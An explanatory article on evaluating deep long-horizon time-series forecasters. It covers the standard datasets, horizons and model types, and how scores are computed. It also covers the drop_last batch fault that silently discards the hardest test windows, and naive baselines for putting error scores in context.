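# Comparing deep time-series forecasters on long-horizon benchmarks: protocol, repeated runs and what the rankings show

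## The forecasting task, the datasets and the kinds of model

Time-series forecasting is the estimation of a quantity's future values from its recorded past. Grid operators forecast electricity demand, road authorities forecast congestion, and health agencies forecast the next wave of influenza. Long-horizon forecasting predicts hundreds of future steps instead of the next few, and many machine learning researchers have worked on it since about 2021. They propose a neural network, train it on a small set of public datasets, and publish a table in which it has lower errors than earlier networks.

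Many of those networks are Transformers, which use attention to weigh parts of their input against one another, as large language models do. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) strengthened doubts about the tables when they reported, in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, that a single layer of weighted sums had lower errors than Transformers. Whether that result or any ranking drawn from these tables holds depends on details of the set-up that can seem routine.

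### The task

A dataset is a grid of numbers with C channels (parallel series, such as road sensors or currencies) and T time steps. The forecaster receives the last L steps of every channel, called the look-back window, and must predict the next H steps of every channel, where H is the horizon. With seven channels and L = H = 96, it receives 672 numbers and predicts another 672.

Training examples come from sliding this pair of windows along the series one step at a time. With L = H = 96, neighbouring examples share 191 of their 192 steps. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026), a survey of small forecasting models, describes the examples as strongly dependent. The number of test windows is therefore not a count of independent samples. Researchers split the series in time order. They train the model on the earliest part, use the next part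 (validation) to decide when to stop training, and take the test windows from the latest part.

One of the two ways to forecast H future values is iteration. The model learns to predict one step, appends its own prediction to the input, and repeats, so small errors compound. Suppose a series follows the rule "next value = 0.99 × current value, plus noise", but the model learns a multiplier of 0.98. One step ahead, the multiplier is off by about one percent. At 96 steps, the correct multiplier is 0.99^96, about 0.38, while the iterated forecast uses 0.98^96, about 0.14.

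A direct multi-step forecaster has H outputs and fits them all at once, so it never uses a prediction as an input. Zeng and colleagues note that iterated forecasts have smaller variance, and recommend them when the horizon is short and the one-step model is very accurate. They recommend the direct method for long horizons, and nearly every model in the current literature uses it.

The switch owes much to *Informer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). The original Transformer produces its output step by step, which is slow and error-prone. Informer gives the decoder (the half of the network that writes the output) a slice of known history, followed by zeros for the unknown steps, along with the time stamps of those steps. To predict a week of hourly temperatures, the decoder takes the preceding five days of readings and 168 zeros, and the network predicts all 168 values in one pass. Zhou and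 colleagues also tested the same network with step-by-step decoding on one of their hourly series. At 336 steps the mean squared errors were close, at 0.207 for one-pass decoding and 0.201 for step-by-step decoding. At 480 steps they were 0.198 and 0.392.

Zeng and colleagues observed that the non-Transformer baselines in the early Transformer papers all forecast iteratively. They suspected that much of the gain reported in those papers came from direct forecasting and had little to do with attention. To test this, they used a linear model that is about the simplest possible direct forecaster.

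Direct forecasting also has a practical drawback. The output layer has a fixed size, so a model built for 96 steps produces no forecast for step 97. Reporting results at four horizons therefore normally means training each model four times per dataset.

### The datasets

The usual suite has nine datasets, though many papers leave out the influenza set and some leave out Exchange. The table combines statistics from Ait Yahia and colleagues with the influenza figures from Zeng and colleagues. The last two columns convert the shortest and longest horizons into real time.

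| Dataset | What it records | Channels | Interval | Steps | Dominant period, in steps | Split (train : validation : test) | 96 steps | 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Oil temperature and six load measures of electricity transformers | 7 | 1 hour | 17,420 | 24 (day) | 6:2:2 | 4 days | 30 days |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same measures, sampled more finely | 7 | 15 minutes | 69,680 | 96 (day) | 6:2:2 | 1 day | 7.5 days |
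| Electricity | Consumption of individual customers | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 | 24 (day), 168 (week) | 7:1:2 | 4 days | 30 days |
| Traffic | Road occupancy on San Francisco Bay Area freeways | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 | 24 (day), 168 (week) | 7:1:2 | 4 days | 30 days |
| Weather | Indicators such as air temperature and humidity, Germany, 2020 | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 | 144 (day) | 7:1:2 | 16 hours | 5 days |
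| Exchange | Exchange rates of eight countries | 8 | 1 day | 7,588 | none | 7:1:2 | about 3 months | about 2 years |
| Influenza (ILI) | US patients with influenza-like illness | 7 | 1 week | 966 | about 52 (year) | 7:1:2 | 24 steps: 5.5 months | 60 steps: 14 months |

Zhou and colleagues collected the ETT (electricity transformer temperature) data in two Chinese counties between July 2016 and July 2018. The four ETT datasets are two recordings, each at two sampling rates, so half the results in a comparison on the eight datasets other than influenza come from just two recordings. The standard split covers only the first 20 months (12 for training, 4 for validation, 4 for testing), leaving roughly the last sixth of each recording unused.

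Published descriptions of these datasets contain errors. One table in Zeng and colleagues lists the ETTm sets at five-minute intervals, while their appendix gives 15 minutes. The appendix is correct, because the ETTm sets have 69,680 rows, exactly four times the 17,420 in the hourly ETTh sets. Exchange has 7,588 rows, too few to cover every day of its stated span from 1990 to 2016, so 720 rows may cover rather more than two years.

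The Weather dataset covers a single calendar year. Under a 7:1:2 split, the training part ends in mid-September and the test part runs from about 19 October to the end of December. Models are therefore tested on late autumn without having trained on any late-autumn data, and their scores measure accuracy only for that part of one year.

Unlike the other datasets, the influenza set is too short for a horizon of 720, with only 966 weekly values. *Autoformer* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses horizons of 24, 36, 48 and 60 weeks and a look-back window of 36. The paper describes the series as lacking obvious periodicity, which is surprising because influenza peaks in winter. Part of the explanation may be that a 36-week window never contains a full year.

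### Where 96, 192, 336 and 720 come from

Informer established much of the protocol: the ETT data, mean squared and mean absolute error as the scores, test windows shifted by one step, and bold type for the best result. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026), a critique of how the field evaluates its models, also credits Informer with the four horizons, but the horizons in the Informer paper are different. Zhou and colleagues chose them in days: 1, 2, 7, 14, 30 and 40 days on hourly data (24 to 960 steps), and 6 hours to 7 days on the 15-minute data.

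The horizons {96, 192, 336, 720} appear in Autoformer, the Transformer that Wu and colleagues published the following year. They fixed the look-back window at 96 and used the same four horizons for every dataset except influenza. They also assembled the suite of six sources: ETT, Electricity, Exchange, Traffic, Weather and influenza. The modern grid was still incomplete, because their main table includes only ETTm2 from ETT, and their appendix covers all four ETT sets at Informer's horizons. By the time Zeng and colleagues published their paper, the grid had grown to nine datasets at four horizons each, or 36 cells with two error measures per cell.

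The four horizons make sense for hourly data, where they equal 4, 8, 14 and 30 days, but they are arbitrary for data sampled at other intervals. A horizon of 336 steps covers 56 hours of weather, three and a half days of transformer readings at 15-minute intervals, and most of a year of exchange rates. Averaging a model's error at 336 steps across datasets therefore combines tasks that practitioners would treat as separate.

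The conventional horizons persist partly because they let researchers reuse each other's scores. Zeng and colleagues took most of their Transformer scores from the paper on an earlier Transformer, FEDformer. Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) then took baseline scores from Zeng and colleagues for *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*. Anyone who picked more sensible horizons would have to rerun every competing model.

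Different datasets can also share a name. The "Weather" data in Informer are hourly readings of twelve variables from nearly 1,600 places in the United States between 2010 and 2013. This is a separate dataset from the German "Weather" data in the table above, so scores from the two should never be listed in the same column.

### The kinds of model

Early Transformer forecasters treat each time step, or something close to it, as a token, the unit that attention compares. Comparing all pairs among L tokens takes on the order of L² operations, and much of the design effort went into avoiding that. Informer computes full attention only for the few positions whose attention is most sharply focused. Autoformer separates trend from seasonal movement inside the network and matches whole stretches of the series that lie one estimated period apart. FEDformer applies attention to frequency components.

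Linear models drop all of this. For one channel with look-back values x, the forecast is

ŷ = Wx + b

where W is a matrix with one row per future step and one column per past step. Each future value is a weighted sum of the L past values plus a constant. Zeng and colleagues proposed two variants besides the plain version. DLinear splits the window into a moving average (the trend) and a remainder, applies a separate linear layer to each, and adds the results. NLinear subtracts the window's last value, applies one linear layer, and adds the value back.

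DLinear sounds richer than the plain version, and in one sense it isn't. Ait Yahia and colleagues spell out why. Taking a moving average is itself a linear operation, so write it as a matrix M. The trend is Mx and the remainder is x − Mx. With one weight matrix for each part, the forecast is

W₁Mx + W₂(x − Mx) = [W₁M + W₂(I − M)]x

where I is the identity matrix, and the bracket is just another matrix of the same size as W. Any forecast rule that DLinear can express, a plain linear layer can express too. The split doubles the parameters and changes how training proceeds, which may still affect the score.

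PatchTST, the model of Nie and colleagues, is a Transformer that uses short segments of the series, called patches, as tokens. Each patch is 16 steps long and a new one starts every 8 steps, so a look-back of 336 steps yields 42 tokens. This cuts the number of token pairs in attention by a factor of 64 compared with using one token per step. A look-back of 512 steps yields 64 tokens, hence the "64 words" in the paper's title.

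iTransformer turns the comparison sideways: each channel's whole look-back window becomes one token, and attention operates across channels. The cost now grows with the square of the number of channels, which is trivial for the seven channels of ETT and considerable for the 862 of Traffic.

TimeMixer is a mixer, a model built from multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of linear layers with a simple non-linear function between them. It averages the series down to several coarser time scales and combines seasonal and trend components across those scales. Forecasting models remain in use as baselines for years. For example, *Dualformer* (2026), which learns from both the time and frequency views of a series, still lists DLinear, FEDformer and TimeMixer among its baselines.

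Period-folding models are the smallest. SparseTSF takes a window of 720 hourly values, smooths it, and folds it into a grid of 30 days by 24 hours. It then forecasts each hour of the day from the same hour on earlier days, using one linear map shared by all 24 hours. Mapping 30 past days to 30 future days takes 900 weights and the smoothing filter takes 25, for a total of 925 parameters. A full linear layer for the same task has 519,120. This reduction depends on the period being known and stable, and the Exchange dataset has no period to fold by.

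Pretrained forecasters train on large collections of series and then forecast a new one without further training. TimesFM has about 200 million parameters. Chronos scales the values in a series and sorts them into bins, which turns the series into a string of symbols, and trains language-model architectures of 20 to 710 million parameters on these strings. Moirai comes in three sizes, from 14 to 311 million parameters. Putting such a model in the same table as DLinear compares two different procedures, because DLinear has trained on the earlier part of the series it forecasts.

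### Channel independence

PatchTST and the linear models are channel-independent, meaning they forecast each channel from only that channel's own past. This property matters as much as their architecture. All channels share one function, with one set of weights, that maps L past values to H future values. In code, a batch of B windows with C channels becomes a batch of B × C single-channel series.

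The number of parameters then does not depend on the number of channels, and each channel provides extra training data for the shared weights, so a single window of Traffic yields 862 examples. However, the model cannot use a jam at one sensor to forecast readings at the next sensor down the road, whereas a channel-dependent model such as iTransformer can, at least in principle. Ait Yahia and colleagues, following earlier work by Han and colleagues, describe the choice as a trade-off between capacity and robustness, because channel-dependent models can represent more but channel-independent ones are less affected when the data drift away from the training period.

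PatchTST and FEDformer differ in at least two ways, their tokens and their treatment of channels, so a gap in their scores does not by itself show which of these caused it.

### Instance normalisation

Drift is also the reason for instance normalisation, which most recent models use in some form. Let μ be the mean and σ the standard deviation of the look-back window x, computed separately for each window and channel. The model f operates on a rescaled window, and a final step restores the scale:

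x̃ = (x − μ) / σ

ŷ = σ · f(x̃) + μ

If every value in the window rises by 10 degrees, the mean rises by 10, x̃ doesn't change, and the forecast rises by 10. If every value doubles, the forecast doubles. A model with this wrapper can therefore forecast at levels absent from its training data, which is useful for the Weather set, whose test period is in autumn. However, the wrapper removes the level from the network's input. If unusually high oil temperatures tend to fall back towards normal, the network can't use that tendency, because it can't detect that a window is unusually high.

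Some models, including SparseTSF, subtract only the mean. NLinear similarly subtracts the last value. A linear model stays linear when only the mean is subtracted, apart from any constant term, but dividing by σ makes it non-linear. Ait Yahia and colleagues note that this division is the only non-linear step in most forecasters called "linear". The benefit of normalisation varies by dataset. SparseTSF's developers report that it mattered on ETTh1 and ETTh2 but had little effect on Electricity and Traffic.

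Instance normalisation is different from the benchmark's standardisation, though the two are easy to confuse. The benchmark standardises each dataset once, using each channel's mean and standard deviation over the training period, and the scores stay on that scale. A model that uses instance normalisation applies it to each window separately and reverses it before the error is computed.

### What a results table looks like

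The gaps between methods in these tables were once very large. On ETTm2 at 336 steps, Wu and colleagues reported a mean squared error (MSE) of 0.339 for Autoformer and 1.363 for Informer. The table below is more typical of recent results. It shows figures for three methods from 2025 that Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto present without names. Lower scores are better for both MSE and mean absolute error (MAE). Bold marks the best score in each row for each measure, and underlining marks the second best, including ties.

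| Dataset | Horizon | A: MSE | A: MAE | B: MSE | B: MAE | C: MSE | C: MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | 96 | **0.311** | 0.354 | <u>0.312</u> | **0.349** | <u>0.312</u> | <u>0.351</u> |
| ETTm1 | 192 | **0.352** | 0.379 | <u>0.355</u> | **0.372** | 0.361 | <u>0.378</u> |
| ETTm1 | 336 | **0.381** | <u>0.401</u> | <u>0.392</u> | **0.395** | <u>0.392</u> | <u>0.401</u> |
| ETTm1 | 720 | **0.439** | 0.439 | 0.466 | **0.431** | <u>0.453</u> | <u>0.438</u> |
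| ETTm2 | 96 | <u>0.170</u> | <u>0.254</u> | **0.165** | **0.250** | 0.173 | 0.258 |
| ETTm2 | 192 | <u>0.236</u> | <u>0.298</u> | **0.230** | **0.293** | 0.238 | 0.301 |
| ETTm2 | 336 | <u>0.294</u> | <u>0.336</u> | **0.292** | **0.333** | 0.297 | 0.338 |
| ETTm2 | 720 | <u>0.388</u> | <u>0.394</u> | **0.381** | **0.384** | 0.393 | <u>0.394</u> |

Method B has 12 of the 16 bold scores, and a paper proposing B would report that count. On ETTm1, though, A has the lowest squared error at every horizon, while B has the lowest absolute error. Which of them forecasts ETTm1 better depends on how much weight one gives to large errors.

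In the first row, only 0.001 separates the bold result from the underlined one. As is typical, the table has no column showing whether that order would hold in a second training run with different random starting weights. Wu and colleagues ran every experiment three times but left the fluctuations out of their main results because of limited pages, according to their slides, *NeurIPS2021 Autoformer* (2021). Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto ask, more broadly, "When a model reduces MSE by 0.003, what has truly improved?"

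The table also omits the look-back window. On ETTm2 at a horizon of 336 steps, the three methods from 2025 have errors between 0.292 and 0.297, while Zeng and colleagues reported 0.274 for NLinear in 2022. The newer methods may be less accurate, or NLinear may have done better because it had more history to work with; Zeng and colleagues gave it 336 past steps. The table also doesn't show who ran each competitor, how much tuning each received, or whether the test code scored the same windows for all of them. It has no row for a forecaster that learns nothing, such as one that repeats the previous day, so a reader can't tell from the table alone whether an error of 0.439 at a horizon of seven and a half days is good.

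## Computing the test score

A benchmark score is the average of millions of errors. Two researchers with the same forecasts can still get different scores if they cut or scale the series differently, or if their code skips some of the test windows.

### Splitting and scaling

The ETT split is 12, 4 and 4 months, and the code counts a month as 30 days, so the test part of the hourly sets has 120 days, or 2,880 steps. *TFB* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark covering 25 multivariate datasets, gives the same length. The split is also written as 6:2:2, which can mislead because the ratio applies only to the first 20 months, as Ait Yahia and colleagues specify. Applying it to all 17,420 rows of ETTh1 gives a test part of 3,484 hours that ends about four months later, and the resulting scores aren't comparable with the published ones.

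The other datasets are split 7:1:2 into training, validation and test parts. An annotated copy of Informer's data-loading code, *1. 参数设定模块(main_informer)*, shows that the code rounds the training and test parts down and gives the leftover rows to validation. The 7,588 days of Exchange become 5,311 for training, 760 for validation and 1,517 for testing.

Next comes standardisation. With m_c and s_c as the training mean and standard deviation of channel c, every raw value r, in all three parts, becomes

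z = (r − m_c) / s_c

The scaling must use statistics from the training part only, because a forecaster working at the end of the training period would not know the later values. The choice also affects the score. If the standard deviation of the whole series were 1.2 times that of the training part, scaling by the whole series would divide every squared error by 1.44, which would lower the mean squared error by 31% without any change in the forecasts.

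A standardised MSE of 1 means that the typical (root-mean-square) error equals one training standard deviation. A forecaster that always outputs the training mean of each channel would score exactly 1 on the training data. On the test data, its score in a channel is roughly

(test variance + (test mean − training mean)²) / training variance

which exceeds 1 if the level has moved far enough or the swings have grown. A score of 1 is therefore easy to beat on one dataset and hard to beat on another. For a single channel it is possible to convert back to real units. If a temperature channel has a training standard deviation of 8 degrees, an MSE of 0.25 corresponds to a typical error of 0.5 × 8 = 4 degrees. The published average mixes channels with different standard deviations and often different units, so it has no such translation.

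### From windows to one number

Informer's loading code starts the test slice L steps early, inside the validation period. The first test window can then forecast the very first test step. This leaks nothing, since a forecaster on that date would already have those L values. It also makes the number of test windows independent of the look-back. With T test steps and windows shifted by one step, the number is

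N = T − H + 1

For ETTh1 at H = 720, the number of test windows is 2,880 − 720 + 1 = 2,161. *Generative Pre-Trained Diffusion Paradigm for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (2024) gives the same count for a look-back of 512 steps, although it lists the horizon as 712, which doesn't match that count. If the 512-step look-back also had to lie inside the test part, only 1,649 windows would remain.

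Let z be the true standardised value and ẑ the forecast for window i, channel c and step h. The two scores at one horizon are

MSE_H = (1 / NCH) · Σ_i Σ_c Σ_h (ẑ − z)²

MAE_H = (1 / NCH) · Σ_i Σ_c Σ_h |ẑ − z|

and many papers then average across horizons:

MSE = (MSE_96 + MSE_192 + MSE_336 + MSE_720) / 4

On ETTh1 at H = 720, the first formula averages about 10.9 million squared errors (2,161 windows × 7 variables × 720 time steps). They come from only 20,160 distinct readings, because each reading is a target in up to 720 windows.

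### What the averages hide

Errors usually grow with the horizon, so the longest horizon has the most influence on the four-horizon average. Exchange is an extreme case. Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted a full linear map to it and obtained an MSE of 0.084 at 96 steps and 0.916 at 720. A ten percent improvement at 720 steps would lower the average more than eliminating the error at 96 steps. On Electricity, the same kind of map scored 0.133 and 0.203, so the short horizons still affect the average substantially.

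The days of the test period don't count equally either. On ETTh1 at H = 720, the first and last test hours each fall in a single window, while an hour in the middle falls in 720. The first 30 days and the last 30 days each make up a quarter of the test period but get only about 17% of the weight. At H = 96 the weighting is nearly even. The scores at the two horizons therefore differ partly because they weight the weeks differently.

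Across the 798 Exchange windows at H = 720, the first forecast step falls on test days 1 to 798 and the last on days 720 to 1,517, so the two ranges share only 79 days. A plot of error against forecast step would mostly compare errors from different periods of the currency market.

Channels can also contribute unequally to the average MSE. Standardisation gives each channel a variance of 1 in the training part, but a channel that becomes more volatile afterwards produces larger errors. Suppose six of seven channels have an MSE of 0.2 and the seventh has 2.0. The average is 0.457, and the seventh channel supplies 62.5% of it. A second model with a 20% lower MSE on that channel would rank higher even if its MSE were 20% higher on the other six, because its average would be 0.434.

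Different models can also come first on MSE and MAE, as happened on ETTm1 in the table of 2025 methods. For example, if model P is off by 0.5 on each of ten points, and model Q is off by 0.3 on nine of them and by 1.5 on the tenth, P has the lower MSE (0.25 against 0.306) but Q has the lower MAE (0.42 against 0.5), because squaring gives more weight to Q's one large error.

| | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
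| Model P | **0.250** | 0.500 |
| Model Q | 0.306 | **0.420** |

Squaring makes Q's one large miss count for 2.25, nearly three times as much as its nine small misses together. Forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes minimises expected squared error, while forecasting their median minimises expected absolute error. The mean and median differ when the possible outcomes are lopsided. Most of these models train on squared error, which gives them some advantage on MSE over a model trained on absolute error. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, 2025) uses MSE as its main score because MSE penalises large outliers and matches earlier work. This choice is defensible, but researchers should make it before seeing the results, and reporting both scores takes little effort.

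Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto recommend plotting the error of each window, which would show much that averages hide, because a few windows with abrupt shifts or outliers can have errors very different from the rest. On at least one standard dataset, those windows are at the very end of the test period, where a common bug removes them.

### The drop-last fault

Test code feeds windows to the model in batches to save time. The final batch is usually incomplete, because the number of windows is rarely a multiple of the batch size. PyTorch, the library most of these projects use, has a data loader setting named drop_last that discards this incomplete batch. The setting does little harm during training, because the loader shuffles the windows and leaves out different ones on each pass. During testing the windows stay in date order, so the setting always removes the latest ones.

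On Exchange at H = 720, the 1,517 test days give 798 windows. With a batch size of 32, the loader fills 24 batches with 768 windows, discards the other 30 and averages the score over the 768. With a batch size of 512, it fills one batch and discards 286 windows, or 36% of the total. Each discarded window also removes one day from the end of the test period, so the last 286 days do not affect the score.

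On ETTh1 at the same horizon, 2,161 windows fill 67 batches of 32, and the loader drops the remaining 17. With a batch size of 128, 256 or 512, it drops 113. A larger batch size therefore doesn't always mean more dropped windows, although the maximum possible number, one less than the batch size, does grow. The table gives the same calculation for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Test steps | Windows, H = 96 | Windows, H = 720 | Dropped at H = 720, batch 32 | Batch 128 | Batch 512 |
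|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | 2,880 | 2,785 | 2,161 | 17 | 113 | 113 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | 11,520 | 11,425 | 10,801 | 17 | 49 | 49 |
| Electricity | 5,260 | 5,165 | 4,541 | 29 | 61 | 445 |
| Traffic | 3,508 | 3,413 | 2,789 | 5 | 101 | 229 |
| Weather | 10,539 | 10,444 | 9,820 | 28 | 92 | 92 |
| Exchange | 1,517 | 1,422 | 798 | 30 | 30 | 286 |

The influenza set has only 134 test windows at its longest horizon of 60 weeks, so a batch size of 256 would leave no complete batch and therefore no score.

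Dropping a few percent of the windows would hardly change the score if they resembled the rest. Qiu and colleagues tested this on ETTh2 at H = 336, which has 2,545 windows, by varying the batch size with drop_last on. The second column below is calculated from the window count, and the other figures are their error scores.

| Batch size | Windows dropped | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
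| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | **0.4120** |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | **0.4084** |
| 64 | 49 | **0.3999** | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
| 128 | 113 | **0.3750** | 0.4539 | 0.3921 |
| 256 | 241 | **0.3561** | 0.4360 | 0.3825 |
| 512 | 497 | **0.3483** | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

PatchTST's error falls by 17% from the top row to the bottom. FEDformer has the lowest error when the code scores every window, but PatchTST has the lowest once the loader drops 49 windows, less than 2% of the test set.

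The same figures indicate how much harder the last windows are to forecast. If only the test batch size changed between rows, PatchTST averaged 0.4203 over all 2,545 windows and 0.3750 over the first 2,432, so its average over the last 113 must have been about 1.40, nearly four times its error on the rest. The average over those last windows is about 1.21 for DLinear and 0.84 for FEDformer. All three models had trouble with the final weeks of the series, but FEDformer had the least, so dropping those weeks improved its score the least.

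Qiu and colleagues consider it inappropriate to discard these samples unless all methods use the same strategy. Models with the same batch size would then be tested on the same windows, but the ranking would still be based on a test that leaves out the hardest part of the test period. In practice, batch sizes differ because researchers choose them for training speed and memory. A smaller model leaves memory for larger batches on the same graphics card, so its developers can give it an easier test without knowing it.

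### History of the fault and a before-and-after comparison

The setting came from the Informer code, which later projects copied. Qiu and colleagues found it in the implementations of FEDformer and PatchTST, among others. According to Ait Yahia and colleagues, both the TFB benchmark and the repository of FITS, a small linear model that works on frequency components, documented the fault. *XCTFormer* (2026) attributes the setting in older work to a wish for batches of equal size, since a plain average over unequal batches gives a biased score.

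SparseTSF, the period-folding model, has published scores from before and after the correction. *SparseTSF* (2024) used a batch size of 256 on datasets with few channels. Its original MSEs and the corrected ones from its appendix are listed below, with the number of windows that this batch size drops.

| Horizon | Windows dropped | ETTh1 before | ETTh1 after | ETTh2 before | ETTh2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
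| 96 | 225 of 2,785 | 0.359 | 0.362 | 0.267 | 0.294 |
| 192 | 129 of 2,689 | 0.397 | 0.403 | 0.314 | 0.339 |
| 336 | 241 of 2,545 | 0.404 | 0.434 | 0.312 | 0.359 |
| 720 | 113 of 2,161 | 0.417 | 0.426 | 0.370 | 0.383 |

The error rose most at 336 steps, where the loader had dropped the most windows. It rose there by 7% on ETTh1 and 15% on ETTh2, compared with averages of 3% and 9% over the four horizons. No score on Electricity or Traffic changed by more than 0.010. In the original table, SparseTSF led its nearest competitor on ETTh2 at 336 steps by 0.017, which is smaller than the correction of 0.047 at that horizon.

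The SparseTSF paper concludes that its corrected results agree with its earlier ones. They do agree on ETTh1, where SparseTSF still has the lowest error at every horizon, but not on ETTh2. There, SparseTSF led at all four horizons in the original table but trails FITS at all four and PatchTST at two in the corrected one.

The fault can't explain every change, though. The developers reran FITS with their own choice of frequency cutoff, and took the other corrected baselines from reruns by the FITS team. DLinear's error on ETTh2 at 720 steps rose from 0.436 to 0.588, while FEDformer's on ETTh1 fell from 0.506 to 0.484. FEDformer may have forecast the last windows better than the rest, or the new training run may have produced a slightly better model. Isolating the fault's effect would require scoring the same saved forecasts with and without the final batch.

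### Which code still drops windows

In September 2026, Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the test loaders of sixteen official repositories and the Time-Series-Library, a widely used collection of forecasting models. They picked repositories for models described as small or efficient, so the proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Dates in brackets show when the code was last changed.

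| Test loader | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Keeps the last batch | LTSF-Linear, the code for DLinear (January 2024); FITS (June 2025); SOFTS (July 2025); TimeBase (September 2025); CycleNet (January 2026); SegRNN (February 2026); SparseTSF (March 2026); PhaseFormer (March 2026); TQNet (May 2026); Time-Series-Library |
| Has drop_last on, but tests one window at a time and so loses none | S-Mamba (May 2025) |
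| Drops the last batch | RTSF, the code for RLinear (September 2023, before the fault was public); FreTS (March 2024); PITS (May 2024); TimeKAN (February 2025); Amplifier (March 2026) |
| Drops it by default and points to separate results without the fault | xPatch (April 2025) |

Six of the seventeen still lose windows by default. xPatch deliberately keeps this setting so that its scores match published baselines, and it directs readers to TFB's results for a fair comparison. This shows how the fault persists, since a researcher who is alone in correcting the code gets worse scores than those already published from faulty code.

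A repository's current code may also differ from the code that produced an older table. The DLinear code now keeps every window, but many papers still copy scores that predate the correction. SparseTSF's main table and its tests of look-back length and normalisation all come from the earlier code, although its repository is now correct. Ait Yahia and colleagues therefore advise readers to use only corrected tables when comparing papers.

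Newer papers increasingly address the problem openly. Abdelmalak and colleagues turned the setting off for all their tests, and *Aurora* (2025), which presents a pretrained forecaster, warns that incomplete batches can make results misleading. *Generative Pre-Trained Diffusion Paradigm for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* instead sets the batch size on ETTh1 to 2,161, so that the whole test set fits in one batch and nothing is left over.

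Keeping the last batch can introduce a new error if the code averages the batch scores without weighting them. ETTh1 at H = 192 has 2,689 test windows, which fill 21 batches of 128 and leave one window over. Turning drop_last on omits only that window, the latest in the test period. If the window is kept, an unweighted mean over the 22 batches gives it 1/22 of the total weight, as much as a full batch of 128 windows. *XCTFormer* avoids this by weighting each batch by its size. Summing all the errors and dividing by their number gives the same result and is harder to get wrong.

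Computing a new model's test score correctly does not correct baseline scores copied from other papers. *XCTFormer* takes its baseline results from an earlier paper where possible and otherwise from each model's original paper, so weighting its own batches properly has no effect on those numbers. Anyone who copies a baseline score needs to know how the test loader behind it worked, or else rerun the baseline.

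### What a paper must state

A paper's scores are comparable with others only if it gives the version of each dataset and the split in rows, since "6:2:2" can mean two different splits for ETT. The paper also has to state that the scaling uses only training statistics, and whether the errors are on that scale or in original units. The results table should list every model's look-back length next to the horizon. It should also show MSE and MAE separately for each horizon, so that a reader can see whether a single horizon has a large effect on the average.

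Ait Yahia and colleagues ask authors to set drop_last to False for testing and to say so. Papers should also state the test batch size, the method of averaging over batches, and the source of any score the authors did not compute themselves. The most useful addition would be the number of windows used to compute each score, which readers can check against T − H + 1. For ETTh1 at H = 720, there should be 2,161 windows, so a paper that reports 2,048 has dropped the last 113.

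## Adding naive forecasts, and what the Exchange data show

In the table of three 2025 methods, the lowest squared error on ETTm1 at 720 steps was 0.439 and the highest was 0.466. Ait Yahia and colleagues got 0.574 with a naive forecast, which needs no training and repeats the last observed day over the whole horizon. The best of the three methods therefore had about 24% less squared error than the naive forecast, and the worst had 19% less.

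### Two forecasts that need no training

Let x_t be the last observed value of a channel. The last-value forecast repeats it at every future step h:

ŷ_{t+h} = x_t

The seasonal naive forecast repeats the last full cycle of w steps:

ŷ_{t+h} = x_{t + h − w⌈h/w⌉}

The brackets mean rounding up, so ⌈h/w⌉ is the number of cycles to step back. With hourly data and w = 24, the forecasts for 6 and 30 hours ahead both copy the reading from 18 hours before the last observation, which was taken at the same time of day as the hours being forecast. With w = 1, the formula reduces to the last-value forecast.

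To make a model's score readable, divide it by the naive score on the same test windows:

relative MSE = MSE_model / MSE_naive

A value of 0.75 means the squared error is a quarter lower than with copying, and a value above 1 means copying would have been better. For a single channel, the training variance cancels, so the ratio is the same as in the original units. With several channels, this holds only if the researcher computes the ratio for each channel before averaging.

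Naive forecasts are also a good check on test code. They have no weights, seed or learning rate, and the look-back length doesn't matter as long as it covers one cycle. Two researchers with the same data, split, scaling and test windows must therefore get exactly the same naive score. A mismatch with published values points to a difference in the set-up, so these scores are worth computing before training anything.

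### Naive scores on the eight datasets

The table compares the naive forecasts with the full linear map that Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted with a look-back of 720 steps. The last-value scores come from Zeng and colleagues, who call this forecast "Repeat". The seasonal naive scores come from Ait Yahia and colleagues, who used a daily cycle for every dataset except Exchange, where they used the last value. The final column is the linear map's error divided by the lower of the two naive errors in the row.

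| Dataset | Horizon | Last value | Seasonal naive (daily) | Linear map | Relative MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 96 | 1.295 | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.73 |
| ETTh1 | 720 | 1.339 | 0.655 | 0.434 | 0.66 |
| ETTh2 | 96 | 0.432 | 0.391 | 0.271 | 0.69 |
| ETTh2 | 720 | 0.588 | 0.525 | 0.384 | 0.73 |
| ETTm1 | 96 | 1.214 | 0.423 | 0.307 | 0.73 |
| ETTm1 | 720 | 1.319 | 0.574 | 0.415 | 0.72 |
| ETTm2 | 96 | 0.266 | 0.263 | 0.162 | 0.62 |
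| ETTm2 | 720 | 0.521 | 0.471 | 0.351 | 0.75 |
| Electricity | 96 | 1.588 | 0.321 | 0.133 | 0.41 |
| Electricity | 720 | 1.647 | 0.367 | 0.203 | 0.55 |
| Traffic | 96 | 2.723 | 1.217 | 0.385 | 0.32 |
| Traffic | 720 | 2.811 | 1.185 | 0.449 | 0.38 |
| Weather | 96 | 0.259 | 0.317 | 0.168 | 0.65 |
| Weather | 720 | 0.465 | 0.443 | 0.320 | 0.72 |
| Exchange | 96 | 0.081 | 0.081 (last value) | 0.084 | 1.04 |
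| Exchange | 720 | 0.823 | 0.810 (last value) | 0.916 | 1.13 |

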